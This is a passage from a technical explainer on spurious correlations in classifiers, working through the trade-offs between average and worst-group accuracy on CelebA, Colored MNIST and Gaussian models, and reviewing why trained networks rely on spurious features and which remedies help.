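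For example, suppose a network lowers every man's blond score by 2 because blond men are rare. Scores then centre on 0 for non-blond women, 4 for blond women, −2 for non-blond men and 2 for blond men, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Suppose also that the groups have roughly their CelebA shares (44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men) and that the clusters happen to separate men from women.

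| Thresholds | Chosen for | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | Average | 98.3% | 41.6% |
| One for everybody | Worst group | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| One for each cluster | Average | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| One for each cluster | Worst group | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A single threshold low enough for blond men is too low for non-blond women, and most of the trade-off in the first two rows comes from that conflict. With two thresholds, the men's threshold can be lower by exactly the amount the network lowered their scores. The third row has higher average and worst-group accuracy than either of the first two. A smaller trade-off remains between the last two rows, because the scores still overlap within each cluster.

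The correction uses the spurious feature at prediction time, through the clusters, to undo what the network learned from it. A model can therefore improve its worst-group accuracy without ignoring the spurious feature.

Someone who has to deploy a particular network still faces the trade-off. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model, for instance, may be unable to retrain it or collect more examples of rare cases. It can change only the threshold, so the curve limits what it can achieve. It has to decide how many extra errors on common cases to accept for one fewer error on a rare case, even though a perfect classifier exists among all possible functions.

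Cluster-wise scaling gives such a user more flexibility if the network's internal features are accessible, but it needs enough labelled examples of the rare group in every cluster. CelebA's validation set is about as large as its test set, which has 180 blond men. If the validation set has a similar number, dividing it into ten clusters would leave an average of 18 blond men for choosing each cluster's scaling factors. In a cluster of that size, one misclassification would change the measured accuracy for blond men by more than five points.

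## The case that a noisy core feature makes the trade-off real

Nobody knows how much of the overlap in a CelebA network's scores comes from the photographs and how much from the network. Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, avoids this problem. Its creators added the label noise at a fixed rate, so the frontier of all classifiers can be calculated exactly. The frontier is a line along which average accuracy falls as worst-group accuracy rises.

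### The frontier of Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced the dataset, which starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grey digit images. Digits from 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits from 5 to 9 get a preliminary label of 1. The recorded label is the preliminary label, flipped with probability 25%. The creators then colour each image, usually red if the recorded label is 1 and green if it is 0. The colour breaks this rule 20% of the time in one half of the training data and 10% of the time in the other. Each half contains 30,000 images, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), so the colour matches the recorded label in 85% of the pooled training data, while the digit matches it in only 75%.

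The digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. Because the colour depends on the label after flipping, it carries information about the flips that the digit lacks. In the terms of Ahuja and colleagues, the digit is only partially informative. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that a coloured image contains the same information as the grey digit and the colour together, so nothing else in the image can help.

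Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for the colour. They assume that the two labels are equally common and that the bits are independent given the label. With the numbers above, digit and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of images. They conflict in the other 32.5%, made up of 21.25% where the colour is right and 11.25% where the digit is right.

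Suppose a classifier predicts the shared label whenever digit and colour agree. When they conflict, it follows the digit with probability $q$ and the colour otherwise. Its accuracies are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}} = 1 - 0.25q, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}} = 0.75q, \qquad \mathrm{Avg} = 0.85 - 0.10q.$$

The minority groups are never better off than the majority groups, so worst-group accuracy is $0.75q$, and eliminating $q$ gives

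$$\mathrm{Avg} = 0.85 - \tfrac{0.10}{0.75}\,\mathrm{Worst} \approx 0.85 - 0.133\,\mathrm{Worst}.$$

| Rule when digit and colour conflict | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Follow each half of the time | 87.5% | 37.5% | 80% |
| Follow the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |

No classifier lies above this line. To see why, let $u$ be the probability of predicting the shared label when digit and colour agree. In general,

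$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}} = 0.75q + 0.25(1-u), \qquad \mathrm{Avg} = 0.25 + 0.6u - 0.1q.$$

Adding $0.133$ times the minority accuracy to the average accuracy cancels $q$ and leaves a quantity that increases with $u$, up to 0.85 at $u = 1$. Worst-group accuracy is at most the minority accuracy, so average accuracy plus 0.133 times worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 0.85. This bound also holds for rules that treat the two labels differently, because averaging such a rule with its mirror image leaves average accuracy unchanged and cannot lower worst-group accuracy.

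The line also has to stop at 75%. If the four groups had equal weight, the colour would match the label half of the time and would not help predict it, so the best possible accuracy would be the 75% achievable from the digit alone. A classifier's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed its mean accuracy over the four groups, so it cannot exceed 75% either.

No training method or amount of data can remove this trade-off, but the loss in average accuracy is modest. Giving up one point of average accuracy raises worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points.

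Trained models come close to the 75% limit. On a version with an 80% colour correlation, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 73.6% for their own method. Another method in their comparison reaches 72.9% on the worst group and 76.6% on average. If the labels have the usual 25% noise, the average should be at most 75.7% under any mix of groups. The 0.9-point excess is probably due to chance, since it is about as large as the reported variation between runs.

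Removing the label noise removes the trade-off, even when the colour correlation stays equally strong. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* describes a variant of the dataset in which the colour matches the label as often as in the original (90% and 80% in training, 10% at test), but no labels are flipped. The correlation comes from selecting which coloured digits to keep. A classifier that reads the digits correctly is then right in every group, so the frontier is the point $(1, 1)$.

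### When a noisy core feature still wins

Noise in the core feature is not enough by itself, as the earlier example of a 97% reliable bird and a 95% reliable background showed. To find the general condition, let the core feature match the label with probability $c$ in every group and the spurious feature match it with probability $s$, with both above one half. Suppose again that the features are binary and independent given the label, and that the labels are equally common. When the features conflict, the core feature is more often the right one if

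$$c(1-s) > (1-c)s,$$

which simplifies to $c > s$. The average-optimal classifier follows whichever feature is more reliable and ignores the other.

If a bird's appearance matches its label 95% of the time and the background matches it 90% of the time, a classifier that relies on appearance achieves the best average and worst-group accuracy. The trade-off arises in Colored MNIST because the order is reversed, with the digit's shape matching the label 75% of the time and its color 85%.

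Kamath and colleagues work through a case on each side of the condition. With the original settings, the classifier with the lowest average loss makes the same predictions as one that uses only the colour. In the other case, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 75% in the other. The predictions then follow the digit, but the classifier's scores still depend on the colour. With the labels coded as −1 and 1, the score for a digit that points to 1 is 0.94 if the colour agrees and 0.45 if it doesn't.

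That dependence creates a trade-off in loss but not in accuracy. Kamath and colleagues define loss as half the squared difference between score and label. The classifier with the lowest average loss has an average loss of about 0.16 and a loss of 0.33 in the minority groups, whereas the best classifier that uses only the digit has a loss of 0.18 in every group. Both are 90% accurate in every group. So whether average and worst-group performance conflict can depend on the metric, and training minimizes loss rather than accuracy.

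The simple condition $c > s$ also relies on equally common labels. Waterbirds and CelebA violate this assumption, with about 23% waterbirds and 15% blond people in their training sets. When one label is rare, its rarity counts as further evidence against it. For the core feature to decide every case, it has to satisfy

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the more common label. With 95% and 90% reliability, the condition fails once the rarer label makes up less than about 32% of the data.

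For instance, suppose 20% of the birds are waterbirds. If a bird looks like a waterbird but is on land, the odds that it is one are $\frac{1}{4} \times 19 \times \frac{1}{9}$, or about 0.53. The average-optimal classifier therefore labels it a landbird. It predicts "waterbird" only if the bird looks like a waterbird and the background is water.

| Rule, with 20% waterbirds | Waterbirds over land | Average accuracy |
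|---|---|---|
| Follow the bird | 95% | 95.0% |
| Predict "waterbird" only if bird and background agree | 0% | 96.7% |

The core feature is still more reliable than the spurious one, but maximizing average accuracy now means misclassifying every waterbird over land, for a gain of only 1.7 points. Several spurious features can have the same effect as a rare label. Two independent background cues that are each 90% reliable give odds of 81 to 1 when they agree, which outweighs the odds of 19 to 1 from the bird.

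### Continuous features

With continuous features, the background can change the best guess for examples near the decision boundary even if the core feature is very reliable. The Gaussian model of *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* shows how large the resulting trade-off is. Code the label $y$ and the background $a$ as −1 or 1, with both labels equally common. The classifier sees a core measurement $z_c$ that is normally distributed around $y\mu_c$ and a spurious measurement $z_s$ that is normally distributed around $a\mu_s$. Both have variance 1, and they are independent within each group. A linear classifier gives the core measurement a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of $t$, and predicts the sign of $z_c + t z_s$. This sum has mean $\mu_c + t\mu_s$ for a positive example in a majority group and $\mu_c - t\mu_s$ in a minority group, with standard deviation $\sqrt{1+t^2}$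 in both cases. The group accuracies are therefore

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c + t\mu_s}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - t\mu_s}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right).$$

The table shows the results for $\mu_c = 2$ and $\mu_s = 1$ when the background agrees with the label in 95% of examples.

| Weight $t$ on the spurious measurement | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average accuracy |
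|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.35 | 98.7% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 97.2% |

A weight of one half gains about 0.6 points of average accuracy over the core-only classifier but loses almost seven points on the worst group. That weight is the ratio of the two means, which would be best if there were no minority groups. With minority groups present, a weight of 0.35 is better on both measures, so part of the loss at one half is avoidable. The rest is a real trade-off, because average accuracy peaks near 0.35 and worst-group accuracy peaks at zero.

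The best weight for average accuracy solves

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \mu_c t}{\mu_s + \mu_c t} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2\mu_c\mu_s t}{1+t^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the majority groups' share of the data. Average accuracy rises with $t$ as long as the left side is larger. At $t = 0$ it is larger whenever $p$ exceeds one half, which is why some positive weight then beats none. At $t = \mu_s/\mu_c$ the left side is zero, so that weight is always too large.

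With the same numbers, a classifier that uses only the sign of $z_c$ is 97.7% accurate, and one that uses only the sign of $z_s$ is 80.7% accurate. If a classifier could see only those two signs, the binary condition would apply and the core feature would decide every conflict, with no trade-off. The trade-off comes from the birds whose core measurement is close to zero. A background that agrees with the label 95% of the time gives odds of at most 19 to 1, which can outweigh the core measurement only when $z_c$ is between about −0.74 and 0.74. One bird in ten falls in this range.

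Nonlinear classifiers cannot remove the trade-off. The classifier with the highest possible average accuracy limits the influence of extreme backgrounds, but its average is only about 0.02 points above the best linear classifier's, and its worst-group accuracy is still near 94%. The equal-weight argument from Colored MNIST also applies. When the four groups are equally common, the background does not help predict the label, so no classifier can exceed 97.7% on the worst group. Only the classifier that uses just the core feature reaches that limit, and its average accuracy is also 97.7%.

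How much the trade-off matters depends on how strong the core and spurious measurements are. With $\mu_c = 4$, the core-only classifier makes about three errors in 100,000 examples, so the background can add almost nothing. If the core measurement is weak ($\mu_c = 1$) and the spurious one is strong ($\mu_s = 2$), the core-only classifier's accuracy is 84.1% both on average and on the worst group. The linear classifier with the best average accuracy gets 94.6% on average and 28.0% on the worst group.

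The same dependence on noise appears in research on adversarial robustness, which measures accuracy when an adversary may change each input slightly. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) study two normally distributed classes that overlap. In one dimension, with means at $\pm\mu$, unit variance and a ratio of $r$ between the class sizes, the best ordinary boundary lies $\ln(r)/(2\mu)$ from the midpoint, toward the smaller class. If the adversary can move inputs by $\varepsilon$, less than $\mu$, this distance becomes $\ln(r)/(2(\mu - \varepsilon))$. The two boundaries coincide only if the classes are equally large, and Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier is optimal both with and without the adversary when the class sizes differ. If the classes were instead separated by more than $2\varepsilon$, one classifier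 could avoid all errors in both settings.

### Balanced data and separate classifiers

Under the Gaussian model, a practitioner can still choose a point on the frontier by changing the mix of the training data. In the first example above, training on data in which the background agrees with the label 75% of the time, instead of 95%, would lower the best weight to about 0.14. Tested on the original mix, the resulting classifier would have an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 96.8%. Training on fully balanced data would lower the weight to zero.

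In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether complete balance is necessary. They calculated the average-optimal linear classifier for each of 117,649 training mixes in a Gaussian model and evaluated it on a balanced population. The balanced mix gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of all mixes, many of them far from balanced, gave at least 91.8%.

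One reason is that the groups can be very unequal in size without the background predicting the label. In their model, this happens if 90% of waterbirds and 90% of landbirds are photographed over land. With equal numbers of each kind of bird, the average-optimal classifier then ignores the background and does exactly as well as with balanced data. Balancing all four groups is therefore sufficient to remove the incentive to use the background, but not necessary. No mix can do better than 92.1% in this model, because that is the best possible accuracy on a balanced population.

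Pan and colleagues also tried this with trained networks. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, repeating examples until the groups were balanced gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while repeating them to reach an unbalanced mix chosen with the model gave 54.1%. That comparison needs some caution because the same table lists another method's mean group accuracy (77.7%) as lower than its worst-group accuracy (83.7%), which is impossible.

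In their model the core attribute always equals the label, and the noise is in the measurement that the classifier receives. For a photograph, this measurement could be everything the image shows about the bird, or only what one network has extracted from it. The frontier limits all classifiers in the first case and only that network's last layer in the second. Park and colleagues derive a similar formula for the features inside a network, in which worst-group error falls if the classifier relies less on the differences between backgrounds or if the network separates the classes more clearly. Clearer separation raises $\mu_c$ and moves the whole frontier, so it can raise average accuracy as well.

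*Discovering Latent Groups* instead proposes using separate classifiers for majority and minority examples. A classifier for the minority groups alone would give the spurious measurement a negative weight. Each classifier reaches an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{\mu_c^2 + \mu_s^2})$ on its own groups. With $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 2$, this is 98.7%, compared with 84.1% for the best single linear classifier on the worst group, so the paper estimates that separation could gain 14.6 points. The proposed network is a tree that sends easy and hard examples to different branches.

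Choosing which specialist should classify a new example is difficult because an example belongs to the majority if its background agrees with its label, and the label is what the classifier must predict. The specialists and any rule for choosing between them together form one function from the two measurements to a label. The equal-weight argument covers every such function, so within the Gaussian model the combined system cannot exceed 84.1% accuracy on the worst group. On real photographs, separate branches could do better if training them helped the network extract more information about the bird, but the gain would then come from a less noisy core measurement.

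## Why trained models rely on the spurious feature anyway

Even when the core feature determines the label, so that a perfect classifier exists, networks often rely on the background. Something about training on a finite sample must cause this, and Puli and colleagues looked for the cause in a task simple enough to analyze by hand.

### A linear task with a perfect core feature

In their task the label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the spurious feature $a$ equals the label with probability $\rho$ and its opposite otherwise. The input is a list of $d$ numbers,

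$$x = (B a,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{d-2}),$$

where the $\delta$'s are independent standard normal noise. The second number is the core feature, and it is simply the label. A linear classifier that gives weight only to this number never makes an error. The factor $B$ is greater than one, so the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature. This imitates the common finding that networks learn spurious features first.

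Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the usual log-loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$, on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. They tested it on 1,000 new examples with the agreement reversed ($\rho = 0.1$). After 50,000 passes through the data, it classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

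Weighting those two numbers by the training mix gives an average accuracy of about 84%. Using the spurious feature alone would give 90%, and using the core feature alone would give 100%. The core feature would also give higher worst-group accuracy, so this classifier has not traded worst-group accuracy for average accuracy.

The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$, so the optimizer was not stuck. The classifier classified the majority examples using the spurious feature and fitted the minority examples using their noise, which does not help on new examples. A network with a hidden layer of 200 units failed in the same way on 3,000 examples.

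### Why memorizing the minority can take smaller weights

The margin of an example is $y\,w \cdot x$, which is positive if the classification is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. When a linear classifier can fit all the training data, multiplying its weights by a larger number always lowers the log-loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and what matters is their direction. With gradient descent, this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which solves

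$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

The core rule, with a weight of 1 on the core feature, satisfies the constraints with a squared norm of 1. The alternative is a weight of $1/B$ on the spurious feature. That gives majority examples a margin of 1 at a cost of only $1/B^2$, but it gives minority examples a margin of −1, so the noise weights have to add 2 for each of them. In many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular and have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. A weight vector of $2/d$ times the sum of $y_i\delta_i$ over the $k$ minority examples therefore adds about 2 to each minority margin and has little effect on the others. The total squared norm is roughly

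$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B = 10$, $d = 300$ and three minority examples, the formula gives a squared norm of 0.05, far below the core rule's 1. With about 100 minority examples, as in the simulation, it gives 1.34, so the core rule has the smaller norm. A mixture of the two has a smaller squared norm than either, about 0.57, with a core weight of 0.57, a spurious contribution of 0.43 and noise supplying the rest. The actual classifier relied on the spurious feature even more than in this rough calculation, probably because the calculation ignores the noise in the majority examples.

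Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes the argument rigorous. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, if

$$n > N_0, \qquad k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \frac{1}{3n}$ the max-margin classifier has $B\,w_{\text{sp}} > w_{\text{core}}$, meaning that the spurious feature contributes more to its score than the core feature does. In words, the training set must be large enough, fewer than a tenth of its examples may belong to the minority, the noise must have many dimensions for each minority example, and the spurious feature must have a large scale. The margin of a new minority example is then normally distributed around a negative number, so accuracy on the minority is at most 50%.

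The theorem doesn't cover the simulation, which has only about three dimensions per minority example. The formulas in the proof give $C_2 \approx 0.7$ and $C_1 \approx 5.6$ million, so with 1,000 training examples the condition requires about 45 million dimensions per minority example. Puli and colleagues emphasize that a classifier can fail in this way with fewer weights than training examples. The simulation shows this, but with these constants the proof guarantees it only for datasets of more than 100 million examples.

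Constants in such proofs are usually very loose, so the real threshold is surely much lower, but it may be close to the simulation's settings. With 200 dimensions instead of 300, the classifier still put some weight on the spurious feature but reached 100% test accuracy.

### Losses that keep margins equal

The max-margin classifier only needs margins of at least 1, so they can be large for majority examples and small for minority ones. Puli and colleagues show that requiring equal margins changes the result. If every training example has the same margin $b$, then for each $i$

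$$w_{\text{core}} + B\,w_{\text{sp}}\,(y_i a_i) + y_i\, w_{\text{noise}} \cdot \delta_i = b.$$

Because the noise is random, when there are more examples than weights, all these equations can hold only if $w_{\text{noise}} = 0$. They then reduce to $w_{\text{core}} + B w_{\text{sp}} = b$ for the majority and $w_{\text{core}} - B w_{\text{sp}} = b$ for the minority. Both hold only if $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, which leaves the core rule.

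They call loss functions that push towards equal margins "margin control". One version adds a penalty to the log-loss,

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda f(x)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's score, so that the loss starts to rise again once the margin is large. Three other versions use different formulas with the same shape. In the linear task, margin control reached essentially perfect test accuracy within 5,000 passes. Ordinary squared loss should work there too, since its only minimum puts every margin at exactly 1.

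The result depends on the core feature having the same strength in every example. Suppose it equals $0.4y$ for half of the birds and $1.6y$ for the other half, and that the spurious feature, with values −1 and 1, agrees with the label 95% of the time. The core feature still determines the label, but a linear classifier cannot give all birds the same margin using that feature alone, so minimizing squared loss also puts weight on the spurious feature to even out the margins. With unlimited data, the weights that minimize squared loss are about 0.35 on the core feature and 0.59 on the spurious one, and the resulting classifier misclassifies every minority bird. The max-margin classifier for the same population uses only the core feature. A deep network could avoid the problem by first mapping weak and strong core features to the same internal value, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

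Puli and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network (ResNet-50) and a pretrained language model (BERT) on real data. They compared margin control with ERM and with Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first model misclassified. None of these methods uses group labels for training, but in this comparison Puli and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose settings for every method.

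| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Margin control, worst of four versions | 79.4% | 75.9% | 67.8% |
| Margin control, best of four versions | 82.8% | 80.5% | 69.9% |

Each number is a mean of only two runs, and ERM's result on CelebA varied by more than nine points between runs. Margin control's advantage over ERM on CelebA is clearer when the settings are chosen without group labels. ERM's worst-group accuracy there fell to 57.5%, while the four versions of margin control scored between 70.3% and 76.7%. Their worst-group accuracy also remained higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

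Puli and colleagues report only worst-group accuracies for these experiments, so the results don't show whether average accuracy fell. They also gave the two classes different target margins or loss scales because one label was much rarer than the other. Seo and Han got large worst-group gains on CelebA just by scaling the two classes differently after training. Some of the gain from margin control may likewise come from trading average accuracy for worst-group accuracy.

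### Geometric and statistical skew

Max-margin classification doesn't always lead to reliance on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues begin with data that has only four possible inputs, each combining a core feature of −1 or 1 with a spurious feature of $-B$ or $B$. The max-margin classifier for these points ignores the spurious feature, however strong the correlation. They then identify two properties of richer datasets that make the classifier rely on it.

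Geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others. In one experiment, max-margin classifiers fitted to features computed from handwritten digits needed a larger weight norm as the number of training examples grew. The suspected reason is that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult digits. A small minority group has fewer such examples, so a classifier can separate it with a smaller norm than the whole dataset needs.

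For example, suppose the majority includes birds whose core feature is only $0.2y$, while the weakest core feature among the few minority birds is $y$. The spurious feature is $y$ for majority birds and $-y$ for minority birds. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every bird a margin of at least 1. A classifier with a core weight of 1.67 and a spurious weight of 0.67 achieves the same margin with a norm of only 1.8. It fits the training data perfectly, without noise or memorization, but it will misclassify any new minority bird with a core feature weaker than 0.4.

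Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general bound. If $r$ is the norm needed to separate the minority divided by the norm needed to separate all the data, both using only core features, then with a spurious feature of −1 or 1

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If $r$ is close to 1, the spurious weight must be close to zero.

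Statistical skew comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. It affects even the four-point data. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the majority determines most of the first steps and the spurious feature gains weight. Later steps could correct this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. With $B = 1$, majority share $p$, weights that start at zero and the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w \cdot x}$, which behaves much like log-loss, the weights after training time $t$ are

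$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

| Training time $t$ (with $p = 0.95$) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.98 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight never returns to zero. Its relative importance declines only because the core weight keeps growing, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training time $t$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this decline, proportional to $1/\ln t$, also occurs in more general tasks without geometric skew, and that the decline is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger.

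The classifier makes no errors on the four-point data at any point in the table, because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight. The spurious weight causes errors only on new examples with an unusually weak core feature or an unusually strong spurious one. After a training time of 100, the classifier would misclassify a minority bird with a core feature below 0.37.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested statistical skew in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. But when the spurious feature changed at test time, networks trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy than networks trained on the original two copies.

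### Larger models and noisy core features

The best-known experiment on model size points to a trade-off. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports results for networks of increasing width trained on CelebA, with each group weighted equally in the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where the models were linear classifiers on random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Worst-group accuracy was highest with 90 combinations, at 73.4%, and was at most 57.6% for models that fit all the training data. Without the group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

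Group weights affect which errors a small model makes, but they stop mattering once a model fits every training example. For linear models, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier.

The study attributes the failure of large models to the number of examples each strategy has to memorize. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, so the squared norm it needs grows with their number. A model that uses the core feature has to memorize every example whose core feature points the wrong way, so the squared norm it needs grows with the size of the whole dataset.

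This explanation assumes that the core feature is noisy. In the theorem, its sign is wrong for at least 16% of examples. If the core feature determined the label, a model using it would have nothing to memorize, and the argument would no longer explain why models rely on the spurious feature. In that case, Puli and colleagues get models to rely on the spurious feature by giving it a larger scale.

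Some of the trade-off in the study's simulations is also forced because the core feature is noisy. In the simulated data, 90% of examples belong to the majority, and a classifier that uses only the core features can reach at most 84.1% accuracy in every group. The classifier with the highest possible average accuracy gets about 93% on average but only 46% on the minority. The best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, and the largest models had about 45%. The large models may therefore have ended up close to the classifier that maximizes average accuracy, even though the equal group weights were meant to make them rely on the core features. The simulations cannot show whether size would do as much harm with a perfect core feature.

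Subsampling, which discards majority examples until all groups are the same size, reversed the effect of network size. A large network trained on the 3.4% of CelebA's training data that remained had 88.9% average and 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.7% and 74.4% for the small network trained on all the data. The small network was therefore not on the frontier, and its average accuracy did not require such low worst-group accuracy. Seo and Han's scaled ERM network had higher average accuracy than the subsampled network, at 92.2%, but lower worst-group accuracy, at 82.1%. The two networks used different architectures, but their results could easily lie on the same curve.

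### Learning rate, weight decay and batch size

ERM is a less stable baseline than results tables suggest. Puli and colleagues trained it on CelebA with eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero). Worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points, and only two combinations exceeded 60%. Margin control exceeded 70% with all eight, although its additional settings, which ERM lacks, were tuned for each combination using group labels.

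The best ERM run used a larger learning rate and stopped after 13 passes, with a loss of about 0.4 in both majority and minority groups. Puli and colleagues think that large steps and strong weight decay make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, so ERM acts like margin control. Shrinking the weights doesn't always help. In the linear task with 800 dimensions, a very small penalty on the squared weights raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and larger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. A penalty on large weights favours the spurious feature because its scale lets the model use it with only a small weight.

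Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested learning rates much more widely. Like Puli and colleagues, they assume that the core feature is perfectly informative in the training data, and they also assume that it is harder to learn than the spurious one. They trained several kinds of network, mostly until the networks classified every training example correctly. Across synthetic and partly synthetic datasets, higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, up to the point where training broke down. Since the networks all fit the training data, the difference in test accuracy comes from how they fit it.

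They attribute this to large steps, which quickly make a network's scores large. Early in training the network follows the spurious feature, so it becomes confidently wrong about minority examples, and these come to dominate the loss. Suppose 5% of examples belong to the minority, and the network gives every majority example a margin of $m$ and every minority example a margin of $-m$. The minority then accounts for 18% of the total log-loss when $m = 1$ and about 98% when $m = 5$. A large learning rate therefore acts much like giving the minority more weight, but needs no group labels. In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks were later more accurate if minority examples had at some point made up a larger share of the loss.

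This is nearly the opposite of Puli and colleagues' explanation, in which large learning rates help by keeping scores small. Both could be right about different stages of training, with large scores early and limited margins later. But Puli and colleagues' best run stopped early, when its loss was still substantial, while most of Barsbey and colleagues' networks trained until they fitted all their training data. It is clearer that large learning rates help than why they do.

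Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study batch size, the number of examples used for each training step. They too assume, by definition, that a core feature always matches the true label. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks learned the colour first and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it, as one would expect if networks memorize noise.

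Li and colleagues model each training example as a player in a game whose strategy is to train either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. They conclude that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut part, while training on small random batches favours the core part. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the network already contains two such separate parts. They also use squared loss. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the core rule is the only minimum of squared loss when there are more examples than weights, so training on the full dataset would eventually find it. Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore cannot hold for all models, although the experiments support it for small networks on coloured digits.

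### What more data would cure

These causes have different remedies. Memorized noise is mostly a problem of too little data. In the linear task, reducing the dimensions from 300 to 200 removed the errors. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 1,500 examples would probably work too, because it gives the same ratio of dimensions to examples. The added data must include minority examples, because adding only majority examples would leave the minority about as easy to memorize. In the condition $d \ge C_1 k \ln(3n)$, the threshold for $d$ grows linearly with the number of minority examples, $k$, but only logarithmically with the total number of examples, $n$.

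Adding minority examples also shrinks geometric skew if they include the hard cases that were missing. Statistical skew doesn't depend on the number of examples. The solution for the four-point data depends only on the majority share $p$ and the training time $t$, so a million examples with the same $p$ would give the same weights at time $t$ as a thousand.

| Remedy | Memorized noise | Geometric skew | Statistical skew |
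|---|---|---|---|
| More minority examples | Helps | Helps if they include hard cases | Helps by making the mix more even |
| More data in the same mix | Helps if the dimension stays fixed | Uncertain | No effect |
| More weight on minority groups | No effect after full training | No effect after full training | Helps |
| Subsampling the majority | Uncertain, since a smaller dataset is easier to memorize | Helps | Helps |
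| Much longer training | No effect | No effect | Helps slowly |
| Loss that equalizes margins | Helps with more examples than weights | Can fail in linear models | Helps on the four-point data |

The entries apply to linear classifiers with a fully predictive core feature. They explain why giving rare groups more weight can fail while discarding most of the data succeeds, even though both balance the groups. They also show that even when the data force no trade-off, one can appear between trained models for a reason that neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would remove.

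### From linear classifiers to pretrained networks

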